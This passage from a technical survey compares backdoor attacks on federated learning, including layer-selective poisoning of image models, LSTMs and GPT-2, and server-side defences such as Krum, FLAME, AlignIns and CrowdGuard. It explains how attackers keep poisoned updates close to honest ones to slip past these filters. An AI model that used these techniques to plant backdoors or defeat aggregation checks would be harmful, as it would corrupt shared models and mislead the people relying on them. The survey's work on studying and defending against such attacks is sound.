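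The gain in stealth depends on that rerun of the older attack. Zhuang and colleagues reported an acceptance rate of 93% for it on ResNet18 under FLAME, higher than the new attack's 89.5%. Foroughi and colleagues also report each attack success rate from its best run, but many of their figures for still older attacks are identical to the averages that Zhuang and colleagues published. Foroughi and colleagues describe the backdoors as persistent but report no test in which the malicious clients leave.

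### Learning which layers to choose

*POLAR*, by Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), replaces the one-at-a-time ranking with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward. Each layer $l$ has an adjustable number $\theta_l$ that determines its chance of being in a trial selection:

$$p_l = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_l}}$$

The malicious client draws many selections at random. For each one, it inserts the chosen backdoored layers into the honest copy and calculates

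$$\text{reward} = S(\text{honest copy with the selected layers}) - S(\text{backdoored copy})$$

Suppose the fully backdoored copy succeeds 95% of the time. A selection containing layers A and B succeeds 93% of the time and gets a reward of −2, while one containing only layer C succeeds 10% of the time and gets −85. The client greatly lowers the probability of the second selection, and over many trials it becomes more likely to choose A and B. An extra penalty discourages large selections. Because the client tests whole groups of layers, it can find layers that work well together but look unimportant when tested individually.

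The method learns which layers carry the backdoor, and the penalty keeps the number of layers low. The reward formula contains only the success rate on the client's own copy, so it doesn't measure whether the server accepted the update. Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe this as learning from the server's feedback.

The results allow a comparison of the same attack in three papers. All three used 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, and similarly uneven data. These are attack success rates in per cent, with best runs in the two 2026 columns and averages in the others:

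| Network and defence | Zhuang's attack, 2023 | Rerun, 2025 | POLAR, 2025 | Rerun, 2026 | Layer Smoothing Attack, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, MultiKrum | 90.1 | 87.9 | 91.2 | 84.2 | 92.0 |
| ResNet18, FLAME | 90.2 | 93.0 | 92.7 | 82.1 | 97.0 |
| VGG19, MultiKrum | 75.9 | 41.5 | 83.4 | 56.8 | 88.1 |
| VGG19, FLAME | 60.7 | 59.6 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 93.0 |
| Five-layer network, MultiKrum | 74.9 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 70.8 | 75.3 |
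| Five-layer network, FLAME | 74.9 | 75.7 | 78.6 | 65.6 | 66.3 |

POLAR's biggest lead over the older attack was about 42 points, on VGG19 with MultiKrum, but the lead is 7.5 points when compared with the figure Zhuang and colleagues reported themselves. Under each defence, the older attack's results on VGG19 differ by more than 30 points between papers, which is more than most of the improvements in the table. Both successors may well be better, but it is hard to tell by how much.

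Yu and colleagues also tried every pair of layers in ResNet18, which took far longer than running POLAR. The best pairs succeeded between 87.3% and 94.5% of the time across two defences and two ways of dividing the data, about as often as POLAR's selections. This is good evidence that two well-chosen layers can be enough for a working backdoor in that network.

The choice of layers mattered more than their number. In one test, POLAR selected eight layers without the penalty and succeeded 76.2% of the time. With a moderate penalty, it selected five layers and succeeded 90.6% of the time. With a stronger penalty, it also selected five but succeeded only 37.8% of the time, presumably because it selected the wrong layers.

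### Language models

*SDBA* (Choe, Park and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to models that predict the next word. It trains the backdoor into one kind of layer at a time and keeps the others unchanged, rather than swapping finished layers. Within the chosen layers, it can also avoid the weights that change most, much as Neurotoxin does for the whole model.

They first tested an LSTM, an older kind of language model that processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The layer that feeds each new word into that summary was the easiest place to plant the backdoor, but the backdoor soon faded. The layer that carries the summary forward could hardly hold a backdoor on its own. Poisoning both layers made the backdoor last longer.

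GPT-2 is a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which relates words to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word's features. The best place for the backdoor was the first layer of the feed-forward part. Every block has such a layer, so the type of layer mattered here rather than its height in the stack.

Choe and colleagues connect this with earlier research in which feed-forward layers worked like a memory that recognises patterns in the input. Size may also have helped, since the first feed-forward layer in GPT-2 has four times as many weights as the attention layer that did worst in their comparison. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the second feed-forward layer is the same size and did less well than the first.

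In the main experiments, ten clients took part in each round, one of them malicious during the attack. On GPT-2 without a defence, SDBA's success rate stayed above 50% for 565 rounds, compared with 391 for Neurotoxin and 355 for an ordinary attack. When the server clipped large updates, SDBA lasted 561 rounds and Neurotoxin 423.

The lead was less consistent on the LSTM. With clipping, the success rate stayed above 50% for 107 rounds instead of 61. Under FLAME it did so for 62 rounds instead of 55, and when the server added weak noise, both attacks lasted 25 rounds. Choe and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, so the small differences may be chance.

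On GPT-2, the backdoor lasted longest when the attacker trained all the weights in the chosen layers, instead of avoiding those that change most, as Neurotoxin does. At least in this model, choosing the layers seems to have done more for persistence than avoiding those weights.

### Are the critical layers always near the output?

For image classifiers with a patch trigger, Zhuang and colleagues found that upper layers were more likely to be critical. They found the last layer of ResNet18 to be critical whether the trigger was a square, an apple or a watermark, and regardless of the network's starting weights.

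On the same network, the critical layers changed with the type of trigger. When a second network generated a trigger for each picture, 41% of the layers were critical, compared with 9% for a patch. With a photo filter that changed the look of the whole picture, only three convolutional layers were critical, and the last layer was not. Perhaps the network has to learn to recognise the filter before it can link it to a class, whereas a patch with sharp edges is already easy to detect.

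The number of critical layers also depended on how the attacker trained the backdoor. Slower, longer training spread the backdoor over as many as ten of ResNet18's 62 layers, while faster training kept it to four or five. The analysis therefore partly measures the training procedure rather than a fixed property of the network.

Text models fit the hypothesis less well. Zhuang and colleagues trained BERT and DistilBERT to classify sentences and found that the critical layers included attention weights near the output and other layers in various blocks, but not the final layer. In an LSTM trained to predict words, the only critical layer was the encoder, the bottom layer, which turns each word into numbers. That makes sense for a trigger made of particular words, because changing the numbers for those words affects few other sentences.

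Choe and colleagues had found that a different layer was the best place for a backdoor in an LSTM. Swapping layers shows which layers hold the backdoor after the attacker has trained the whole model, while training one layer at a time shows which layers can hold one on their own. An attacker who wants to alter as little as possible may care more about where a backdoor can go, but a defender who wants to repair a model poisoned throughout would need to know where it ended up.

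### Backdoors and memorised examples

Research on memorisation offers another test of the hypothesis. Networks often memorise odd examples, such as a mislabelled picture, that don't follow any general rule. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) found that this memory is usually outside the last few layers, where earlier work had placed it.

They measured how much the memorised examples contributed to the gradients in each layer. They also reset single layers to an earlier stage of training and checked whether the model still remembered the examples. This test closely resembles the first round of swaps in Layer Substitution Analysis. Finally, they retrained the reset layers on clean examples only. Most layers were unnecessary for remembering the examples, and the layers that contributed were generally not the last ones.

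Maini and colleagues found that the memory of a training example was often confined to about five neurons or channels (a channel is the output of one filter in a convolutional layer), scattered across layers. They also developed a training method that pushes memorised examples into neurons chosen in advance. Switching those neurons off cut accuracy on the memorised examples from 100% to 3%.

If a backdoor is a kind of memorisation, this counts against the idea that it belongs in the upper layers. Zhuang and colleagues reply that a backdoor teaches the model one rule that covers thousands of pictures, whereas a set of odd examples needs many separate exceptions and so more changes to the weights. This explanation is reasonable for patches but less convincing for edge-case backdoors, such as Southwest planes labelled as trucks, where the model may have to learn a small set of unusual pictures.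 Running the layer analysis on such a backdoor would be a good test.

The two studies agree that a backdoor does not need most layers, and the evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence on whether the layers it does need are the upper ones. If backdoors, like memorised examples, depend on only a few neurons, an attacker who alters a critical layer with a million weights may need to change only a few of that layer's neurons.

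### When the lower layers are frozen

Some federated systems let clients change only the upper layers. In the federated transfer learning setup in *Let's focus* (Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues, 2026), the server trains a network on public data and then freezes its lower layers, so clients train only the classification layers on top. This setup should suit an attacker well if those layers could link any trigger to the target class.

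Older attacks worked poorly when the lower layers were frozen. Arazzi and colleagues used ten clients, one of them malicious, and poisoned about 1% of the images. Fixed triggers, including a split one, succeeded between 0.5% and 4.8% of the time on four image datasets. A3FL, which fits the trigger to the model, succeeded between 10.0% and 31.2% of the time. The frozen layers had never learned to detect these triggers, so they didn't pass on a signal that the upper layers could use. The low poisoning rate probably hurt the fixed triggers too, since many earlier experiments poisoned a third or half of the malicious client's data.

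Arazzi and colleagues' attack, FB-FTL, builds its trigger out of features that the frozen layers already detect. The attacker uses GradCAM to find the parts of a picture that most affect its classification and puts the trigger there, so that it covers up the features of the original class. The attacker then adjusts the trigger until the triggered picture produces nearly the same gradients in the model as real pictures of the target class, so that the trigger supplies that class's features.

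FB-FTL succeeded 68.5% to 91.1% of the time on the same four datasets, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On three medical image datasets, its highest success rate was 96.7%, on a four-class set of retinal scans. On two text datasets, where the attacker replaced the most influential words in a sentence, it succeeded 71.2% to 100% of the time.

The trigger's position mattered at least as much as its content. When Arazzi and colleagues put a similarly fitted trigger in the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures, the attack succeeded 32.3% of the time, even with 30% of the images poisoned. Also covering the picture's main features with random noise raised this to 40.0%, and the full attack reached 91.1%.

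The main results come from a server that used the FoolsGold defence, which helped the attacker. The honest clients' updates resembled one another, so FoolsGold wrongly treated them as a coordinated attack and reduced their influence, while the malicious client kept its full weight. On street-view house numbers in particular, the attack did better with FoolsGold than without it.

As with other fitted triggers, it is unclear how much of FB-FTL's success comes from the poisoning, because Arazzi and colleagues don't test the trigger on a model trained only by honest clients. Two of their results suggest that the trigger itself accounts for much of the success. With a single attacker, increasing the number of clients from ten to 100 cut the attacker's share of the clients from 10% to 1% but lowered the success rate by at most about five points. When the malicious client left halfway through a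 20-round run, the success rate fell by only about 5%, although a lasting backdoor could also explain that.

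## How can a server recognise malicious updates?

A server can compare each update with the other updates, with one trained on data it trusts, or with what the same client sent earlier. It can also run the returned models and compare their outputs. Comparisons of whole updates often miss attackers who change only a few layers, so newer defences examine particular layers, the signs of the largest changes, or the activations inside the model. In the papers that propose them, most of these newer defences cut the attack success rate to a few per cent. Avoiding false alarms on honest clients with unusual data is harder.

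### Distance to the other updates

Krum, which dates from 2017, keeps the single update that lies closest to its neighbours. Suppose $K$ clients return updates and the server wants to allow for $f$ malicious ones. The score of client $k$ is

$$\text{score}(k) = \sum_{j \in N_k} \lVert \Delta_k - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_k$ contains the $K - f - 2$ updates nearest to $\Delta_k$. The lowest score wins.

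With five clients and one attacker, Krum scores each update by adding the squared distances to its two nearest updates, then selects the update with the lowest score. Suppose the honest clients change a weight by 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and the attacker changes it by 5.0. Krum selects the update of 1.0, which scores 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, while the attacker scores 3.6² + 3.9² ≈ 28.2. But if the attacker sends 1.05 instead, it scores 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, and Krum selects the malicious update. In a real network, an attacker can stay near the centre on most weights and put the backdoor in the remaining ones.

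Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates. Bulyan, from 2018, uses Krum repeatedly to choose $K - 2f$ updates and then, for each weight, averages the $K - 4f$ values nearest the median. With $K = 20$ clients and tolerance for $f = 4$ attackers, it chooses 12 updates and averages only four values per weight. This limits how much an attacker can change any one weight, though F3BA still got past Bulyan in some tests. Bulyan also discards much of what honest clients have learned.

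These rules assume that honest updates lie close together, which is often false with non-IID data. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdGuard*, tested Krum with 20 clients whose data differed strongly, nine of them malicious. Krum rejected all 11 honest updates and selected a malicious one, and the backdoor then succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 80% without a defence. (Nine attackers among 20 clients is one more than Krum's guarantee allows.)

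Filtering updates can make a backdoor attack more successful, even when clients hold similar data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) reports a CIFAR-10 test in which a fixed trigger succeeded 67.6% of the time under plain averaging and 97.5% under Multi-Krum. Multi-Krum probably kept malicious updates and rejected honest ones that would have diluted them.

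The server also has to guess $f$. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by estimating the probability that each client is honest. It averages the updates, weighted by these probabilities, then lowers the probabilities for clients whose updates are far from the average, and repeats until the average converges. The method still relies on distance and assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

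### Groups, trusted data and past behaviour

FLAME (2022) measures the angle between every pair of updates and looks for one group of similar updates that contains more than half of the clients. It rejects everything outside that group, shrinks oversized updates to the median norm, and adds random noise to the combined model. The shrinking and noise should weaken any backdoor that gets through.

The search for a single majority group produces many false alarms. In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) tested FLAME on four image datasets with non-IID data and 20 clients, four of them malicious. Across all datasets and attacks, FLAME rejected at least 99.8% of malicious updates but also 31% to 32% of honest ones. That is about five of the 16 honest clients, which would leave 11 of the 20 clients, the smallest majority FLAME can accept. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from about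 70% to 57%, although some of that loss may come from the noise FLAME adds.

FLTrust gives the server a reference of its own. The server trains the global model on a small clean dataset to get an update $\Delta_0$, and then gives each client a trust score

$$t_k = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0)\big)$$

The server rescales every client's update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages them in proportion to their trust scores, which are zero for negative cosines. If three clients have cosines of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1, their updates get weights of 75%, 25% and 0%. An attacker gains nothing by enlarging an update, and the rule doesn't require an honest majority. But an honest client whose data is very different from the server's also loses influence, and a malicious client that trains mostly on clean data can get a high score.

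FLDetector checks whether each client's updates are consistent over time. In the simple model of honest training used earlier, each round moves a weight towards the client's preferred value by a fraction $c$ of the distance between them. If the weight is 5 below that value and $c$ is 0.1, the client's update is 0.5. If the global weight then rises by 1, the next update should be 0.4. FLDetector makes this kind of prediction for the whole network, using an estimate of the loss's curvature. It averages each client's prediction errors over several rounds and, if the clients fall into two clear groups, rejects the group with the larger errors.

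An attacker who invents a new update every round should be hard to predict, but a client that trains normally on the same poisoned data may be as predictable as an honest one. The server also has to know which client sent each update, whereas Xu and colleagues assume that clients send updates anonymously.

In DeepSight, the server feeds random inputs to each returned model and compares the outputs with those of the global model. It also uses the changes in the last layer to estimate how varied the client's training labels were, since a client that trains heavily on one target class should appear to have little variety. It then groups similar models and rejects groups with many suspicious members. The grouping is supposed to protect honest clients that have little variety because their data covers only one or two classes. Several of DeepSight's developers also worked on *CrowdGuard*, where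 they argue that predictions on random data are not meaningful.

### How a large model hides a small change

Take a network with 11.2 million weights, and suppose that honest training typically changes each of them by 0.001 in either direction. An honest update then has a norm of

$$\sqrt{11{,}200{,}000} \times 0.001 \approx 3.35$$

The last layer has 5,130 weights, enough to connect 512 neurons to ten classes with one constant per class. Suppose the attacker shifts each of these by a further 0.01, ten times the usual change. The norm of the whole update becomes

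$$\sqrt{3.35^2 + 5{,}130 \times 0.01^2} \approx 3.42$$

which is only about 2% larger. The last layer's own norm rises from about 0.07 to 0.72, roughly ten times its usual value.

Krum has the same difficulty. If honest changes are independent, the squared distance is about 22.4 between two honest updates and about 22.9 between an honest update and the malicious one. Ordinary differences in data can easily produce a larger gap. This helps explain why, in one of Zhuang and colleagues' tests, FLAME and Multi-Krum accepted 93% of the updates that poisoned only critical layers.

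Measuring the last layer alone would catch this attacker but also flag many honest clients. A client with only 3s and 8s raises the scores of those two digits and lowers the others, and much of that change happens in the last layer. Abacha and colleagues tested FedGrad, a defence that looks for unusual gradients in that layer, against ordinary whole and split triggers. It caught at least 99% of malicious updates but also flagged between 43% and 72% of honest ones. Against Neurotoxin on the two CIFAR datasets, it caught 1% of malicious updates and flagged nearly every honest one.

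### Comparing directions and signs

Xu and colleagues' defence, AlignIns, tests every update in two ways. The first test measures the angle between the update and the current global model. The second takes the 30% of weights that the client changed most and calculates the fraction that moved in the same direction as in most clients' updates. If a client's three largest changes are up, up and down, and most clients moved those weights up, down and down, the agreement is two thirds.

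The server rejects an update if either result is more than one standard deviation above or below the median. It then clips the remaining updates to their median norm.

The main experiments used 20 clients, four of them malicious. On CIFAR-10 with non-IID data, three attacks (a fixed trigger, a split trigger and Neurotoxin) succeeded between 1.1% and 2.7% of the time against the defence, compared with 42% to 86% under plain averaging. Without an attack, the defence lowered clean accuracy from 85.1% to 83.8%. F3BA, which uses a fitted trigger, succeeded at most 5.2% of the time, even on data so uneven that the attack succeeded 61% of the time under Bulyan.

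With a fixed trigger and non-IID data, the detection tests were not enough without clipping. The attack succeeded at least 78% of the time against either test alone and 47.0% of the time against both. Adding clipping to both tests reduced this to 1.7%. When all clients had similar data, either test was enough by itself.

A limit of one standard deviation is also strict. If the results followed a bell curve, each test would reject about 32% of honest clients, and two independent tests together would reject more than half. Attackers with extreme results widen the spread, which lets more honest clients through, but false alarms should still be common.

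Abacha and colleagues found many false alarms, and AlignIns often failed to stop attacks. On non-IID CIFAR-10, it caught 31% to 35% of malicious updates but rejected 40% to 42% of honest ones, so an honest client was more likely to be rejected than an attacker. The fixed trigger succeeded 87.8% of the time and Neurotoxin 93.2%, though AlignIns stopped the split trigger. AlignIns also worked well on CIFAR-100 and when clients had similar data.

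Both teams used 20 clients with similarly uneven data, but Abacha and colleagues used a larger network and a different trigger, and their malicious clients trained for longer. Neither paper shows which of these differences matters, so the original figure of about 2% is a poor guide to how AlignIns would perform elsewhere.

### Finding the layers where clients disagree

FedSurrogate first looks for the layers where clients' updates differ most in direction. For each layer, the server computes one minus the cosine between every pair of updates and averages the results. It then divides each layer's average by the median across layers to get a score. If five layers have averages of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the last layer has the highest score, 3. In the experiments, the server always selected the five layers with the highest scores.

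The server then groups clients using only their updates to those layers and provisionally trusts the largest group. Honest clients with different data can also update a layer in different directions, so a second check tries to correct mistakes in the grouping. It measures how well each client's weights in a fixed set of later layers align with the average update, and combines this with the client's earlier scores. The paper describes high scores as typical of honest clients, but its rules contradict this by demoting trusted clients with high scores and clearing suspects with low ones.

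If a client remains under suspicion, the server replaces only the five selected layers of its update with those of the most similar trusted client, and gives the result 0.3 of the normal weight. Rescued clients get 0.7. With 15 trusted clients, one rescued and four with replaced layers, the four supply 1.2 of a total weight of 16.9, or about 7%. Keeping the other layers preserves some of what a wrongly suspected client has learned, but it also keeps any part of a backdoor in those layers, at reduced strength.

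These are Abacha and colleagues' results on non-IID CIFAR-10, in per cent. In all columns except the last, every malicious client used the same fixed trigger in full.

| Defence | Attack success | Malicious acceptance rate | Honest updates flagged | Clean accuracy | Attack success, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.8 | 100 | 0 | 90.3 | 99.5 |
| FedGrad | 0.9 | 0 | 71.5 | 80.9 | 99.9 |
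| FLAME | 1.9 | 0.2 | 31.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 |
| AlignIns | 87.8 | 66.5 | 40.3 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| FedSurrogate | 1.6 | 0.2 | 9.1 | 87.9 | 2.1 |

FLAME stops the attacks about as well as FedSurrogate, but FedSurrogate raises fewer false alarms and so keeps clean accuracy higher. It flagged between 1.1% and 9.1% of honest updates across the four datasets. Against Neurotoxin on CIFAR-100, however, FoolsGold caught 99.8% of malicious clients and flagged 1.0% of honest ones, while FedSurrogate flagged 7.9%. This contradicts the paper's claim that FedSurrogate had the lowest false alarm rate in every test.

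The attack that poisons only critical layers was harder to separate from honest training. On CIFAR-10, FedSurrogate caught 95.5% of the malicious updates and held attack success to 1.1%, but it also flagged 16.4% of honest updates. Abacha and colleagues designed two further attacks using full knowledge of the defence, with success rates of at most 2.5%. They didn't test triggers fitted to the model, and their non-IID tests used only one level of unevenness in the data.

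### Comparing hidden layers on clients' data

In CrowdGuard, clients inspect one another's models. Rieger and colleagues argue that a backdoor must change how some hidden neurons behave even on clean images, where the model's outputs look normal.

Each client runs its own pictures through every returned model and through the global model. For each layer, it measures the distance between the two models' activations and divides this by the distance between its own model and the global model. Then it subtracts one and squares the result, keeping the sign, which shrinks small differences and enlarges large ones. If the client's own model is 0.2 away from the global model, a model 0.22 away scores 0.1² = 0.01 and a model 0.6 away scores 2² = 4.

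The client does this separately for each class and layer, then condenses the results into one number per model. If all models are benign, the numbers above and below the median should have similar distributions. When statistical tests find a clear difference, the client splits the models into two groups, discards the smaller group and tests the remaining models again. Repeating this helps when attackers use different backdoors. The clients then vote. Because malicious clients can vote dishonestly, the server groups similar votes and uses the most common vote in the larger group.

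The standard test had 20 clients, nine of them malicious, and a backdoor triggered by a natural feature in CIFAR-10 images. CrowdGuard caught every malicious model and flagged no honest one. Rieger and colleagues report the same perfect result for pixel triggers, for swapped labels, and for 100 clients with 49 attackers. The exception was the first round of training from scratch, when CrowdGuard accepted every model according to the paper's text but rejected every model according to its results table. The backdoor didn't take hold in either case.

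CrowdGuard raised no false alarms in two tests where clients had unusual data. In one, each of ten clients had pictures from a single class that no other client had, and CrowdGuard identified the four attackers. In the other, all 20 clients were honest and 40% of them shared the same main class. These are better tests of false alarms than most papers include. However, the comparison with other defences covers a single round, so CrowdGuard's perfect score there means only that it judged nine malicious and 11 honest models correctly.

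CrowdGuard has an advantage over filters that an attacker can imitate, because the attacker can train its model to produce ordinary activations on its own pictures but doesn't have the other clients' pictures. BaFFLe also uses clients' data but checks only final predictions, and it let a backdoor that CrowdGuard stopped reach 80% success. The experiments don't include fitted triggers, which might change the hidden layers less and so be harder to detect.

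### Testing for the backdoor itself

Unusual data and a backdoor can both make an update look odd, so some defences test for an effect that only a backdoor should have. *BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) has the server plant a harmless test task in the global model before sending it out. The test task pairs pictures unrelated to the main task, such as handwritten letters when the model classifies photographs, with labels from the main task.

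The method relies on a finding that a new backdoor can preserve an older one with the same target class. Suppose the server teaches the model to classify 100 letters as birds. Honest clients' training doesn't reinforce this association, so the models they return might classify perhaps only ten of the letters as birds. If a malicious client has been training a backdoor that also targets "bird", its model might still classify perhaps 80 that way. The server runs this test for each class and flags any client whose model's accuracy on the letters exceeds a threshold. The server doesn't need to know the trigger, and a flag suggests which class the attacker is targeting.

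The weakness is that a model has to assign even a strange picture to some class, and it may favour one class without any attack. Li and colleagues found that planting the test task made this bias worse in a CIFAR-10 model when client data was uneven and the test pictures were handwritten characters. An honest client's model might then pass the threshold just because it assigns most strange pictures to the same class, so Li and colleagues consider the method's effectiveness questionable. Their own defence, Coward, uses the opposite effect, in which a new backdoor weakens an older one.

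*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to distinguish unusual data from attacks. Its system, Argus, works without a server. Participants exchange models directly with their neighbours, and each tries to reconstruct a trigger from every model it receives. A neighbour whose data is mostly one class can cause a false alarm, because honest training on that data also makes its model more likely to classify pictures as that class.

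The participant therefore asks the sender's other neighbours what they found. If the model contains a real backdoor, they should reconstruct similar patterns, such as pixels concentrated in the same corner; otherwise each will find a different, scattered pattern that depends on its own data. Argus lowered attack success from over 70% to below 7%, with accuracy within five points of what a perfect filter would give. It focuses on small patches, and a faint trigger that differs for every picture might leave no common pattern.

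### Detecting poisoned prompts

*SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) builds a detector in advance, using the frozen picture encoder of federated prompt tuning. The server takes public pictures, adds a trigger of faint fitted noise to some, and passes them all through the encoder. It then trains a small network to tell the outputs of clean pictures from those of triggered ones. In the paper's plots, the two kinds of output form clearly separate groups.

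During training, each client sends the encoder's outputs for its pictures along with its prompt. The server counts how many outputs the detector flags and rejects the clients with the most. These are the attack success rates, in per cent, with a quarter of the clients malicious in the standard tests:

| Dataset | No defence | FLAME | SABRE-FL | No defence, very uneven data | SABRE-FL, very uneven data |
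|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 41.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Pets | 16.3 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 12.8 | 7.3 |
| Textures | 34.8 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 12.6 | 11.1 |
| Aircraft | 93.9 | 16.4 | 7.6 | 81.3 | 89.6 |
| Food | 20.6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 56.7 | 37.3 |

In the standard tests, SABRE-FL beat FLAME on every dataset with hardly any loss of clean accuracy. With very uneven data it helped much less, and on aircraft images it didn't help at all. These weaker results undercut the claim that triggered pictures leave the same signature whatever the data.

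SABRE-FL rejects a fixed number of clients in every round, so it would reject honest ones even if nobody attacked. Khan and colleagues don't report how often it rejects honest clients, but rejecting one or two extra made little difference to clean accuracy. Missing attackers did more harm, and attack success on textures rose to 25.5% when four malicious clients were not rejected.

The detector also learned from the same kind of noise trigger that the attack used, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would detect other triggers, such as the fitted patch in ShadowFPT. The detector depends on clients to submit genuine outputs for the pictures they trained on, which a malicious client has no reason to do.

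### What the server has to see

All of these defences need to examine each client's contribution separately, and most need something more:

| Defence | Further requirements |
|---|---|
| Krum and Bulyan | A limit on the number of attackers, below half for Krum and a quarter for Bulyan |
| FLAME and DeepSight | An honest majority |
| FLTrust | A small clean dataset that resembles the clients' data |
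| FLDetector | A record of each client's earlier updates |
| AlignIns | Fewer than a third of clients malicious, for its theoretical guarantee |
| FedSurrogate | An honest majority and a record of each client's earlier scores |
| CrowdGuard | An honest majority, clients' data and protected hardware |
| BackdoorIndicator | Unrelated pictures for the test task |
| SABRE-FL | Encoder outputs from clients and an estimate of the number of attackers |

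With secure aggregation, the first requirement isn't met, because the server can't see individual updates. Suppose two clients want to change a weight by 0.3 and 0.5. They agree on a random number, say 7.1, which the first client adds to its change and the second subtracts. The server receives 7.4 and −6.6, which sum to the correct 0.8. But it can't recover either client's change, and the distance between 7.4 and −6.6 doesn't show how far apart the changes are, so Krum, FLAME and the others can't work with these numbers.

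Without secure aggregation, the server sees individual updates and may be able to infer things about the clients' data from them. SABRE-FL also requires clients to share outputs from a frozen encoder, although Khan and colleagues argue that these reveal less than gradients would.

CrowdGuard tries to avoid the choice by using protected areas of a processor that even the computer's owner can't read. Clients send encrypted models to such an area on the server, which forwards them to similar areas on other clients' machines. Each side can check what code the other is running before it sends anything. Inspecting 20 models took about 30 seconds per client. But the privacy depends on the hardware, and researchers have extracted data from such areas before. Rieger and colleagues don't consider those attacks. Hospitals and banks may well have suitable machines, but many phones don't offer this protection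 to ordinary apps.

A defence that assumes an honest majority can also fail even when most clients are honest. FedSurrogate kept attack success below 1.6% with up to 35% of clients malicious, but attack success rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%. The majority also has to hold among the clients picked in each round. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, attackers make up at least half of the group in about 2.5% of rounds, or five rounds in 200. With model replacement, one such round could be enough to plant the backdoor.

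## Can a backdoor be removed or limited without finding the attacker?

Filters that check individual updates often reject honest clients, and most can't work when secure aggregation hides those updates. A server can instead limit how much any client changes the model, or repair the model afterwards. Both approaches have cut attack success to a few per cent in some experiments, usually with some loss of accuracy on clean inputs. But each relies on an assumption about the backdoor, and attackers can often choose a backdoor that violates it. Recent work gets better results by combining a filter with a repair.

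### Clipping and noise

A server that clips updates can also add a little random noise to every weight of the combined model, to drown out small malicious changes. With $K$ clients that hold equal amounts of data, and a limit $M$ on the norm of each update, the new global model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert \Delta_k \rVert / M)} + \text{noise}$$

If the limit is 2, the server divides an update of norm 8 by 4 and leaves an update of norm 1.5 alone.

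Early tests of this defense gave mixed results. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that settings strict enough to stop their attack also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. Under milder settings, their attack still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients in a round. The defense did well in 2019 in handwriting tests by Sun and colleagues.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) helps explain the disagreement, because clipping and noise worked well in one experiment and badly in another. In the first, they lowered the backdoor's success rate to 16% with almost no loss of accuracy. In the second, on Reddit comments, clipping left three backdoors with success rates of 62%, 60% and 70%, and noise lowered the first two only to 57% and 55%.

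Clipping limits the size of each update, but an attacker who can take part repeatedly can build a backdoor from many small updates. Suppose the limit lets the attacker raise a weight by 0.1 per round, and honest training undoes 5% of the accumulated change per round. The change grows until these effects balance at 0.1 / 0.05 = 2, which is 20 times what the attacker could achieve in one round.

Fenaux and colleagues tested an attacker who enlarges every malicious update to exactly the size limit. One malicious client out of 20 achieved a 90.5% attack success rate on CIFAR-10. They argue that a limit low enough to stop this attacker would greatly reduce the model's accuracy.

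An attacker can also choose a backdoor that needs only a small change to the model. In *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022), malicious clients poisoned only the numbers that represent a few rare words. Clipping that preserved clean accuracy hardly lowered the backdoor's final success rate. The backdoor still worked about 75% of the time with enough noise to noticeably harm performance on the main task.

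Unlike most filters, clipping is compatible with secure aggregation because, as Fenaux and colleagues point out, clients can use cryptography to prove that an update is within the limit without revealing it.

### Reversing contested changes

Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, use the directions of clients' changes instead of their sizes. Each client in effect votes on every weight, by moving it up or down. If the margin of the vote is at least a threshold $\theta$, the server applies the average change as usual. Otherwise it applies the opposite change:

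$$\text{change to weight } i = \begin{cases} +\bar{\Delta}_i & \text{if } \left|\sum_k \mathrm{sgn}(\Delta_{k,i})\right| \ge \theta \\ -\bar{\Delta}_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose six honest clients lower a weight by 0.1 and four malicious ones raise it by 0.5. Plain averaging would raise the weight by (−0.6 + 2.0) / 10 = 0.14, as the attacker wants. But the clients split six to four on the direction, and this margin of two is below the server's threshold of four, so the server reverses the change and lowers the weight by 0.14. If the split were eight to two, the margin would be six and the server would apply the average.

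The rule assumes that honest clients mostly agree. If ten honest clients split six to four because their data differ, the server still reverses the average, moving the weight in the wrong direction for most of them. The threshold also has to exceed the number of malicious clients. If six honest clients split evenly and four attackers all vote the same way, the vote is seven to three, and a margin of four is enough to pass.

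On Fashion-MNIST, with similar data on every client and a threshold of four, the rule cut attack success from 100% to zero and lowered clean accuracy from 93.4% to 92.9%. Clipping and noise left attack success at 100%, even when the clipping limit was 4 and honest updates had norms of around 6. On CIFAR-10, with four of 40 clients malicious, the rule cut attack success from 88.6% to 9.0%, close to the 6.6% that Ozdayi and colleagues measured without an attack. Clean accuracy fell from 79.4% to 77.5%.

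The rule also slows learning, so they suggest turning it on only when the model has nearly finished training. In their experiments, this could still remove an existing backdoor.

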